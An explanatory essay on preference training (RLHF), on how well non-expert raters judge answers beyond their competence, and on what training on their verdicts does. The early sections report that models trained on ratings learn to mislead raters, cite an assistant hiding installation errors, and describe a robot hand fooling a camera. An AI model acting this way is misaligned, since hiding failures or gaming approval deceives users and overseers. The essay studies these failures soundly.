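# How accurately human raters judge work beyond their competence, and what training on their judgements does to a model

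## How human ratings train a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. They then train it on people's judgements of its answers. This second stage is called preference training, and its main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who judge the answers, called raters, include contractors working by the hour and ordinary users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

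*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, explains that nobody can write human preferences down as a formula for a computer to optimise, so developers use a record of people's choices instead. Developers mostly ask for choices because writing example answers is slow and expensive. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, add that people are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing one.

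People can surely pick the better of two birthday poems even if they couldn't write one themselves. It is less obvious that they can do the same with answers to a medical question or with two hundred lines of code, where picking may be easier than writing but still go wrong most of the time. A rater who cannot tell which answer is right will tend to reward the one that looks right, and training will push the model towards producing such answers.

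### One answer through the pipeline

The classic account of the method is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired about 40 contractors and had them write sample answers to prompts, then trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The rest of the training started from this model and used comparisons between answers.

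Suppose someone asks such a starting model whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, and the model produces two answers. Answer A is short. It warns that ibuprofen can weaken several common blood-pressure drugs and refers the user to a pharmacist. Answer B is longer and warmer, and says that ordinary doses are fine if taken with food. A is the better answer, but a rater who knows no pharmacology finds B more helpful and clicks on it. That choice is added to the dataset as a preference for B over A.

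Raters often see more than two answers, because reading a prompt takes time and developers want more than one comparison from it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, had raters pick the best of four. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The job is much the same today. In September 2026, Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, citing the news site 404 Media, described contractors who compare four ChatGPT answers, score each from 1 to 7 and justify their choice in writing. Some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to a document reported by 404 Media and cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

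The comparisons are used to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer raters would choose. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the answer's score. For each pair, training adjusts the network so that the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. A single comparison barely changes the network. But if many raters prefer long, reassuring answers to short, cautious ones, the reward model will learn to score length and reassurance highly, even on questions that no rater saw.

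No one consults a pharmacist at any point in this fitting. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training data about 70% of the time. These figures are respectable, but they measure only agreement, and two raters who both pick answer B agree perfectly whether or not B is correct.

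Developers next train the language model itself, which is called the policy during this stage. The policy answers fresh prompts (about 31,000 in the OpenAI work, with no human labels), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's choice of words departs from the starting model's. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that a reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from, and that a policy without the penalty can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The penalty thus guards against overoptimisation, which is training so hard against a reward model that its score rises while true quality stalls or falls.

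It is a limited guard because it measures distance from the starting model, not whether an answer is true. The starting model already gave the reassuring answer about ibuprofen some of the time, so making that answer more frequent adds little to the distance.

Developers can then collect new comparisons on the new policy and repeat the process. Raters preferred the largest trained model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also reported that it made up information about half as often, 21% against 41%, on tasks such as summarising. This is evidence that training on ratings can make a model more truthful. But the source text for these tasks was in the prompt, and the raters themselves marked the fabrications, so we can infer little from this result about errors that raters cannot see.

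Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation omits the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs, making each chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty remains part of the training objective, which measures every change against the starting model. For the ibuprofen question, the change of method makes no difference in principle, because training still favours B over A.

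### Correctness, the human rating and the proxy

It is easy to run together what developers want, what raters say and what the training procedure optimises. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, keep them apart by defining three rewards, each of which assigns a number to an answer:

- The oracle reward is what the developers truly want, for instance that the answer is right or the program works.
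- The human reward is the verdict of an individual rater, typically under a time limit.
- The proxy reward is an automatic score that imitates the human reward, and it is the only one of the three that the policy trains on.

Researchers can't access the oracle reward directly, so they approximate it with a gold label, the best answer key they can get. Correctness is the share of outputs that are right according to that key. Approval is the share that raters accept as correct, or prefer. The approval-correctness gap is approval minus correctness on the same outputs. If raters accept 75 of 100 answers and 60 of the 100 are right, the gap is 15 percentage points.

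Gold labels are expensive. Wen and colleagues took their reading questions from an existing test, for which three to five people with no time limit had settled the right answer to each question. Their programming problems came with about 34 tests each on average, written by people who were also under no time pressure. Labels that require a specialist also cost more per hour. According to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, the recruiting firm Mercor advertises $50 an hour for generalists who check AI output and up to $350 for someone with expertise in psychiatry.

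An ordinary rating costs much less. Wen and colleagues gave their raters three minutes per reading question and paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. For a program, they allowed ten minutes and paid between $1 and $9, depending on whether the verdict was right and how confident the rater was. Even these ratings are too slow to use inside a training loop. One three-minute rating for each of the 31,000 prompts in the OpenAI work would take 1,550 hours, and the policy would need fresh ratings as it changed. A reward model can score an answer with little computation, so training uses its scores, the cheapest of the three quantities, and hardly uses the most expensive.

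The reward model learns only from the raters' verdicts, so it picks up their weaknesses. If raters are swayed by confident rhetoric, the model will score such rhetoric highly, and it will do so more reliably the better it imitates them. Collecting more ratings of the same kind does not correct this.

The programming half of the same study shows that a reward can inherit raters' weaknesses even without a learned reward model. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to fit one, so they based an automatic proxy on how a pilot group of raters worked. Those raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple, so the proxy rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the official set. It correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The full set of tests, which measured whether a program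 was actually correct, correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. The proxy was therefore the better stand-in for human raters, but it reproduced their shallow checking.

A correlation of 0.59 leaves plenty of room for a proxy and its raters to make different errors. Sometimes a policy finds text that scores well with the proxy but that any person would immediately reject, such as a barely readable summary stuffed with the right words. Developers can catch this by reading a few samples. The approval-correctness gap concerns wrong answers that score well with the proxy and also convince human raters. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces more of these answers and reported that it did.

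### How a task exceeds a rater

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys the reasons raters may be wrong. Three of these concern raters who are honestly doing their best.

A rater may not know enough to judge whether an answer is correct. Someone who reads no Japanese can say which of two English translations of a menu is more fluent, but not which is more accurate. Commercial raters also face this problem. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report on contractors who evaluated Google's chatbot Gemini. Earlier guidelines had let them skip prompts far outside their expertise. The new ones reportedly told them not to, and to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" while noting the gap in their knowledge. Google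 replied that raters also judge style and format, and that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. This reply is fair but limited, and it makes the episode better evidence about how companies evaluate models than about how they train them.

A rater may also know enough to judge the work but have too little time. A tenant who would find the bad clause in a forty-page lease with a free evening to read it will probably miss it with only ten minutes at the agent's desk. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a Guardian article in which a Gemini rater says her time limit shrank from 30 minutes a task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words, sometimes more. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* relays an earlier Bloomberg report of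 limits as short as three minutes for Bard, Gemini's predecessor. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a freelancer working for another AI lab says that the client slashed the time per task and that she and her colleagues went unpaid for work that ran over. These are workers' accounts, mostly anonymous, and they do not establish what is typical, but they suggest that an experiment with a three-minute limit does not grossly exaggerate the time pressure raters face.

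The remaining difficulty is that the rater may never see what the answer is about. A manager who missed a meeting can judge whether the minutes are clear but not whether they are accurate. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that ChatGPT users are in this position whenever the system reads web pages for them, because they rate the answer without having seen the pages. Their example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. A user who sees a clean log cannot tell whether the assistant did not attempt the installation or attempted it, failed and hid the errors. If users assume that a clean log means nothing went wrong, training rewards hiding errors.

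Lang and colleagues prove a theorem about raters who see only part of a model's work. These raters choose, with some noise, whatever seems best given what they can see and what they believe about the rest. If a policy trained on their choices falls short of the true optimum, it must be making its work look better than it is, spending effort on appearances at the expense of the task, or both. The theorem holds only if raters do not know how the policy behaves. A perfect reasoner who knew the policy exactly could correct for everything hidden, but the researchers call that case unrealistic.

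Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched flat images of a simulated robotic hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to position itself between the camera and the object, which looks the same as reaching for it in a flat image.

These difficulties overlap. Casper and colleagues observe that a source the rater has no time to read might as well be hidden. But money can fix some of the difficulties better than others. Casper and colleagues class time pressure and hidden information as tractable, since a developer can pay for longer sessions or put the source on the screen. They class the difficulty of some tasks as fundamental, since a rater with every document and unlimited time may still miss the error. Hiring experts, at up to $350 an hour, postpones that problem until the model attempts work that the experts cannot check either.

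Carelessness is a separate problem from lack of competence. According to International Business Times, one contractor told 404 Media about choosing answers at random or picking the worst on purpose. Better supervision might prevent that, but it wouldn't help a conscientious rater who reads both answers about ibuprofen twice and still picks the wrong one.

Anyone planning to train a model on ratings therefore needs to know whether the raters can judge the task, and whether training on their judgements makes the model more correct or only raises its ratings. Answering one question does not settle the other. Raters who are often wrong may still make a model more correct, provided their mistakes are not all biased in the same direction. Raters who reliably caught the starting model's clumsy errors may also do much worse after training, because the errors that remain are the ones similar raters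 missed.

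## Measuring how accurate raters are

To find out whether raters can judge a task, a researcher needs to know the right answers while the raters do not. In the basic experiment, raters judge a set of outputs under conditions close to those of real preference training, and the researcher compares their verdicts with a gold label for each output. The main difficulties are getting reliable labels and choosing what to count.

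### Where the gold labels come from

The obvious way to measure raters' accuracy is to compare their judgements with those of people who know more or have more time. This works well when careful people agree on an answer, but experts don't always agree. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two experts scored 21 AI-written analyses of lung-cancer data on a seven-point scale, without knowing which system had produced each one, to test whether a package of research procedures improved the analyses. Average scores were 0.39 points higher with the package, but the two experts differed from each other by 0.67 points on average. Their intraclass correlation was −0.15, on a measure that reaches 1 when raters give identical scores and is near zero when they share no view of which outputs are better. Scores this inconsistent can't show whether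 a non-expert's judgements are accurate. The sample is tiny, but the problem is likely to recur wherever experts give an overall score to work that has no single right answer.

For programs, a full suite of tests gives a more mechanical label, which is the same every time. The label can still be wrong, because a program that passes can fail on an input that nobody thought to test, and a faulty test can reject a program that works.

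Researchers can also keep raters ignorant by withholding a source text or giving them too little time to read it. The label then comes from people who read the whole text. This costs little because the "experts" and "non-experts" can be the same sort of person. It models time pressure and hidden information well, but it models missing knowledge less well, since more reading time may not supply that knowledge.

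The last option is to plant errors by inserting a mistake into an output known to be right and checking whether raters find it. The researcher then knows where the error is and can compare how well raters catch different kinds, such as wrong dosages and wrong dates. But people choose which errors to plant, and preference training may favour errors of a different kind. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with automatic detection. A detector that used a model's internal activity spotted flawed programs almost perfectly when the model had been deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on flawed programs from a model they had trained in the ordinary way. Although the detector was software and not a human rater, the result is a reason to test raters on naturally occurring errors too.

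### Sandwiching

Much of this work follows a design called sandwiching. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, credit it to a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It is called sandwiching because the model is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than a second group, the experts. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts grade the result.

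Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician could read, but also on much outdated research and uninformed social media. People with no medical training try to get the model to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or a textbook. They use the method under study until they are convinced that it works, and only then do clinicians check the advice. If the advice is bad, the researchers revise the method and start again.

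The experts must not help before the grading, because the design imitates a future in which nobody knows more than the model. In that future, no clinician could give the non-experts a useful hint. The researchers do need the experts to grade the answers afterwards, so that they can identify the cases where the non-experts felt sure and were wrong.

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran a simplified version. Their participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and the researchers used existing answer keys instead of live experts. One task used MMLU, a set of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a reading test that Wen and colleagues later took their questions from. Its stories are about 5,000 words long and take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. Each question had four options,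 so guessing would score 25%. Working alone, people averaged 57% on MMLU and 49% on QuALITY. When they could chat with the model, they averaged 75% and 77%. The comparison figure for experts on QuALITY is 93.5%. For MMLU it is 90%, which its makers estimated a committee of specialists would score.

The model had at most a small advantage over the unaided participants on MMLU. With a plain prompt it scored 57%, the same as they did, and more elaborate prompting raised its score to 66%. The researchers also excluded one of the five participants on each task, because those two had scored 84% and 89% unaided and beaten the model. The design requires this, since the participants must be non-experts, but it means that the participants' scores of 57% and 49% come from people selected partly for not scoring too high.

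Rating an answer is also different from answering a question. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research on teams of people and AI systems, which found that the teams did worse when the system presented its answer and reasoning before the person had tried the problem. Raters always see the answer first. Researchers can use unaided scores to measure what raters know, but they need a separate test to find out which answers raters will accept.

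### Time, pay and stated confidence

The time limit largely determines what such an experiment measures. QuALITY is a reading test that most educated adults can pass if they have unlimited time, but a five-minute limit makes it a test of what people do when they don't have time to read the material. The limit should match the time raters have for the ratings being evaluated, and trying several limits would be more informative than trying one. Wen and colleagues used one limit per task and list the lack of variation in their raters' ability among the study's limitations.

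The researchers also screened their raters. They hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35 after a ten-question trial, dropping those with very low accuracy, particularly any who simply agreed with the model. They kept 10 of 20 programmers, dropping the careless and those who seemed to be pasting in ChatGPT's verdicts. This kind of screening separates honest error from carelessness, but the remaining raters are probably better than the average crowd of contractors.

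Researchers can pay raters to encourage effort. Bowman and colleagues paid at least $20 an hour with no bonus for accuracy, and report that everyone tried hard anyway. Wen and colleagues paid bonuses for judging programs that depended on accuracy and confidence. Raters earned $9 for a correct verdict at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%. For a wrong verdict, they earned $1 at 100% confidence and $2 at 75%. They earned $2 for choosing "unsure", whatever the right answer was.

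A rater who has no idea whether a program works earns $9 or $1 with equal probability by claiming certainty, which is $5 on average. Claiming 75% confidence earns $3 on average, and admitting ignorance earns $2. More generally, if the rater's verdict has probability p of being right, certainty earns 1 + 8p dollars on average and 75% earns 2 + 2p, so certainty earns more whenever p is above 1/6. A rater who picks the likelier verdict always has at least a 1/2 chance of being right, so a rater who cared only about money would claim certainty about every program.

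A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme under which people earn most, on average, by reporting what they believe. One simple scheme pays $10 minus $10 times the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A rater who is 75% sure and says so earns $9.38 if right and $4.38 if wrong, or about $8.13 on average. Claiming either 100% or 50% would earn the same rater $7.50 on average.

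Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme, which they designed to discourage noncommittal answers, is not a proper scoring rule, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence figures as probabilities. Raters did sometimes choose 75%, so the figures carry some information. But a difference in confidence between two groups of outputs could reflect raters' willingness to gamble as well as how sure they were.

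To measure calibration error, the gap between participants' confidence and their accuracy, Bowman and colleagues grouped answers by stated confidence, compared each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and averaged the differences. Unaided participants had a calibration error of 6 percentage points on MMLU and 17 on the timed stories. On MMLU, help from the model raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, more than it raised their accuracy, and their calibration error doubled to 12 points.

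Researchers using a confidence scale also need a rule for converting each rating into approval or rejection. Wen and colleagues counted ratings above 50% as approval, so "unsure" counted as rejection. Counting "unsure" as half an approval would give a higher approval rate from the same ratings.

### Accuracy, false positives and chance

A rater's accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label, and the error rate is the rest. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the errors come from accepting wrong outputs or rejecting right ones, so researchers use two rates. The true positive rate, t, is the share of right outputs that raters accept. The false positive rate, f, is the share of wrong outputs that they accept. A perfect rater has t = 100% and f = 0%. If t and f are equal, the verdicts carry no information about which outputs are right, because raters accept a wrong output as readily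 as a right one.

Chance level depends on the task. Someone guessing among four options gets 25% right, and someone tossing a coin to accept or reject gets 50%. But if 90% of a model's outputs are right, a rater who approves everything without reading it will be 90% accurate, with a true positive rate and a false positive rate of 100%. Balancing right and wrong outputs in the sample can guard against this. Wen and colleagues did so for most of the outputs in each of their tests, then reweighted the results to match what the models normally produced.

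Comparing a model before and after training is also difficult because raters' false positive rate can rise even if no output has become more persuasive. If training removes only the model's easy mistakes, the remaining wrong outputs are on harder questions, where raters do worse anyway. Wen and colleagues therefore computed the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. They did not tell raters which version had produced an output, and no rater saw the same question twice.

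The decimal places in published results can suggest more precision than the sample size supports. If raters accept 40 of 100 wrong outputs, the 95% margin of error on that 40% rate is about 10 percentage points either way, even if every verdict is independent.

Agreement between raters is much easier to measure than accuracy because it needs no gold label, but it does not determine accuracy. Suppose that two raters judge which of two answers is right, each with accuracy a, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². The 73% agreement among OpenAI's raters in the previous section would then correspond to an accuracy of either about 84% or about 16%, because the formula gives the same result for a and 1 − a.

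Raters' errors are rarely independent, so high agreement doesn't prove that raters are accurate. If 30 of 100 answers contain a plausible mistake that fools every rater, and the raters judge the other 70 correctly, they agree on all 100 but are 70% accurate. Adding more raters and taking a vote would not help. Disagreement, however, does set a minimum error rate. When two raters give opposite verdicts, one of them is wrong, so two raters who disagree on 27% of answers must have an average error rate of at least 13.5%.

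### From accuracy to approval

The rates t and f connect what raters know to what a developer sees, which is approval. Let c be correctness. Raters accept a share t of the right outputs. The remaining 1 − c are wrong, and raters accept a share f of them. Approval, A, is the sum:

A = c·t + (1 − c)·f

Raters make errors when they reject right outputs or accept wrong ones, so the error rate is c·(1 − t) + (1 − c)·f. The approval-correctness gap, A − c, equals (1 − c)·f − c·(1 − t), the share of outputs wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected. The two kinds of error can cancel, so the gap can be zero even when raters do no better than chance. If half of the outputs are right and raters toss a coin, the approval rate, the share of right outputs and the error rate are all 50%.

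Suppose 50% of a model's outputs are correct, and raters accept 80% of the correct outputs (t) and 40% of the wrong ones (f). Approval is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%, and the raters' error rate is 30%. Now suppose training makes every output more convincing but none more correct, raising t to 85% and f to 65%. The table compares this with training that makes the model more correct and leaves t and f unchanged.

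| | Correctness | t | f | Approval | Error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 30% | +10 points |
| More convincing outputs | 50% | 85% | 65% | 75% | 40% | +25 points |
| More correct outputs | 87.5% | 80% | 40% | 75% | 22.5% | −12.5 points |

Approval rises from 60% to 75% in both cases. A developer who measured t and f before training, and assumed they hadn't changed, would calculate from the 75% approval rate that 87.5% of outputs are correct. In the second row, the true figure is 50%. To avoid this error, the developer has to measure the raters again on the trained model's outputs, with fresh gold labels.

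### When the answer key is wrong

All of this assumes that the gold labels are correct. Suppose that one label in ten is wrong, at random, and that raters accept 80% of the outputs that are right and 40% of those that are wrong. If half the outputs are right, the measured false positive rate is 44% instead of 40%, which is a tolerable error. If 90% are right, then out of every 100 outputs, 9 right ones and 9 wrong ones are labelled wrong. Raters accept 10.8 of these 18 on average, so the measured false positive rate is 60%. The rate rises even though the raters are no less accurate, because a better model makes mislabelled outputs a larger share of those labelled wrong.

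Answer keys with this many errors exist, even for questions written by experts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions whose solutions the paper describes as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". The organisers rejected any submission that leading models could already answer. That filter keeps the questions hard, but it also selects for wrong keys, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail when the key is wrong. Reviewers were supposed to catch such cases, but they worked under much the same time pressure as ordinary raters. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes per question and did not have to check the answer fully. The article describes an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which judged about 29%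 of the biology and chemistry answers wrong or misleading in the light of published research.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole set. Outside specialists checked each question, several models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts passed it only if both question and answer looked sound. The team passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 using two independent groups of experts and a final adjudicator, and left 689 unresolved. Many of the revised questions had plainly wrong answers, though some needed a repair only to the accompanying explanation. One question with a wrong answer was about a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. It asked how often drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The listed answer was below 100%, because of rounding differences in the hardware, but in theory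 the model would accept every draft.

Correcting the questions and answers raised models' scores by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% on the items whose question or answer had changed. Part of that rise may come from the audit's method. Models helped to pick out suspicious items, so the audit was more likely to notice a wrong answer key when the models disagreed with it than when they gave the same wrong answer. But experts made the final decisions, and this effect seems unlikely to explain a rise of 38 points.

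A better audit also checks items that nobody suspects. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a study of systems that turn questions into database queries, did this for its reference answers. Two experts independently checked all 73 answers that an earlier analysis had flagged as suspect. They also checked 40 drawn at random from 130 that the analysis had examined and not flagged, and 40 from 305 where the tests had never rejected any model's answer. The last group was needed to estimate how many bad references had gone unnoticed because every model happened to satisfy them. The experts did not see the models' answers, which would have revealed which group an item came from. A third pass settled disagreements and could reach a verdict that neither expert had given.

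The researchers fixed their decision rule before any expert labelled anything, but the size of the result still depended on how they excluded borderline items. The flagged answers did worse than the first control group by 44 points under one method and by 60 under another. A study of raters can use the same procedure by sending experts the "wrong" outputs that raters accepted, mixed with a random sample of the rest, before counting those acceptances as false positives.

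## Non-experts with web search on graduate-level science questions

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, is a widely used test of what non-experts can do with hard science. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its questions and tried to make them hard to answer by searching the web. The main set has 448 questions with four options each. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) report in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* that skilled non-experts got 34% right, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. Experts in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect.

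*USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes these non-experts as holding PhDs in other sciences. They presumably knew how to read a technical article, so most contractors who rate a chatbot's answers would probably do worse.

Guessing among four options scores 25% on average. If a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 34% means that k is 12%. By this rough estimate, a scientist from another field found the answer to about one question in eight after half an hour with a search engine. The same formula gives 53% for the experts, or 65% using their higher score. The estimate leaves out people who find convincing support for a wrong option and so do worse than guessing. If that happened often, the non-experts must have solved more than 12% of the questions to reach 34%.

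### The Diamond subset

Most published scores for language models come from Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model evaluation company Vals AI, a question qualified if the expert validators answered it correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. This rule caps the three non-experts' average at 33.3%, however much they know. *USA* nevertheless gives 34% as the non-expert score on Diamond, so that figure must belong to a larger version of the benchmark.

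The rule can distort the score considerably. Suppose each non-expert has a 34% chance of getting any question right, independently of the others. All three miss a question 28.7% of the time, and exactly one gets it right 44.4% of the time. If we keep only those questions, the same three people average about 20% on them, which is worse than guessing. Three new people of the same ability would still score 34%, because the kept questions are only ones on which the first three were unlucky. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the rule also selects harder ones, and new people would probably score somewhat below 34%. In both cases, the original non-experts' score on Diamond is not a reliable estimate of how non-experts do on graduate-level science in general.

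The rule also favours questions that the experts got right, so their Diamond score is biased upward. Published expert baselines for Diamond differ. *USA* gives 65%, and *GPQA* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluation code, gives 69.7%.

### Why searching helps so little

The 34% score doesn't show where the searches went wrong, but two sample questions that Vals AI reproduces suggest some possibilities. In one, a chemist leaving the laboratory complains that her compounds are "on top of each other", and the question asks what she means. An organic chemist recognises a remark about chromatography, a technique that separates compounds by how far they travel through a material, and knows that compounds which travel together tend to have similar polarities. A non-expert has no reason to search for "chromatography". One of the wrong options, that the compounds are bonding to each other,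 fits her literal words better.

The other question is which of four energy differences would let us tell apart two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. A short-lived state has a blurred energy, and the blur is roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, the blur is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one option, 10⁻⁴, is larger. A searcher might well find this formula but use the constant in joules, the more common unit. The blur would then be about 10⁻²⁵, and all four options would look large enough.

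These are guesses about what a searcher might do, but there is some experimental evidence that finding the right source is a large part of the difficulty. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices hard problems from eight sets of tests. Some participants used only the ordinary internet, and others could also use language models. The groups with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a virology design task for which the researchers gave every participant the key published paper. On that task, the internet-only group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%, a difference too small to draw conclusions from. The researchers suspect that supplying the paper changed the task from finding literature to interpreting it.

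That fits the idea that novices mainly don't know what to look for and can do a fair amount once they have the right document. But I would not put much weight on it alone, because it is one task and its participants had scientific backgrounds and could program. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to help.

There is less evidence about choosing between plausible sources. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), a study of teachers in Sierra Leone, paired each of 100 queries with an AI answer and the text of one of the top five search results, picked at random. Independent teachers rated one of the two without knowing its source, and found more inaccuracies in the search results. So a single page near the top of the results is often a poor answer. The study does not show whether people who compare several pages can pick out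 the good one, and GPQA's questions are very different from a schoolteacher's queries.

People may also stop searching too early because they think they have the answer. Zhang and colleagues' internet-only participants scored only about 35% when they said they were 100% confident. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers wrote 30 two-option questions that they expected people to find hard. People without help got 47% right but were 64% confident on average. On one question only 19% were right, far below the 50% that guessing would give, so most people held a false belief.

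### From answering to judging

GPQA's participants answered questions rather than rating answers, but the simple model of knowing and guessing also applies to rating. Suppose a rater knows the answers to a share k of the questions and judges those correctly. On the rest, the rater accepts a share a of the answers, whether right or wrong. The true positive rate is then t = k + (1 − k)a and the false positive rate is f = (1 − k)a, so t − f = k.

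If half the answers are right, a rater who can judge a share k of them has an accuracy of (1 + k)/2. For GPQA's non-experts, with k at 12%, that is 56%, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The share of the remaining answers that the rater accepts, a, doesn't affect accuracy, but it does affect approval. A rater who accepts half of the answers they cannot judge approves 50% of all answers, so the approval-correctness gap is zero. One who accepts 80% of them approves 76% of all answers, and the gap is 26 percentage points. Two groups of raters with the same knowledge can therefore produce very different gaps, depending on how often they accept answers they cannot judge.

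Non-experts could judge answers more accurately than this model predicts, because a proposed answer gives them something to search for. Searching for "similar polarities" together with "on top of each other" might lead them to chromatography when the question alone would not. They could also judge less accurately than predicted if the answer comes with an argument and the arguments for wrong answers are as good as those for right ones.

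Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with high-school graduates and problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answer. Three other groups also saw either an argument for it, the model's full working (its "reasoning trace") or a summary of that working. A fifth group saw arguments for and against the answer.

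| What participants saw | Right answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Accuracy | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 57.3% |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 66.0% |
| Answer and summary of working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 58.5% |
| Answer and full working | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 64.5% |

Participants who saw only the answer were barely better than chance, and on problems they said they did not know how to solve, they were 47% accurate. The figures are milder than the study's abstract, which calls reasoning traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative". The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by only 4, so if anything it helped people tell them apart. The full reasoning trace did not change acceptance of wrong answers. The share of accepted answers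 that were wrong, which the researchers call false trust, was highest (47%) in the group that saw no explanation.

Each group of 25 people judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones in total, so each acceptance rate has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 4-point rise is well within that margin. With the argument, the gap between approval and correctness also widened from 7 points to 16, which would be a concern in preference training, but that could also be chance. The study is better evidence that non-experts judge these answers badly than that explanations make their judgements worse.

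*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study that gives firmer evidence about persuasion, though with older models. Participants saw models' answers with explanations and rated how likely each answer was to be correct. The questions were either trivia or from the MMLU exam set. Participants rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 59% to 60% of the time, where 50% would mean that the ratings carried no information. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

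In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. People trusted answers with long explanations more than answers with short ones, but the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the simple model, a longer explanation raised *a* but did not change *k*.

Participants also had to choose their own answers to the exam questions after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, slightly less often than the model, which had been right on 39% of those questions.

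Neither study was designed to let people search the web. GPQA's non-experts could search but had no proposed answer to check. Someone rating a science answer with a browser open can search and also has a proposed answer to check, and the 56% above is only an inference about how well that person would do.

### Non-experts with a model to ask

The biology novices in Zhang and colleagues' study were closer to this situation, because they could question several models and check their answers. Ten people without scientific training did the written tests, alternating between working with and without the models. Across the whole study, including the programming tasks, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. These scores are not comparable with GPQA's 34%, because several of the tests asked participants to pick every true statement from a list of four to ten. Even with four statements,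 guessing would succeed only about one time in sixteen.

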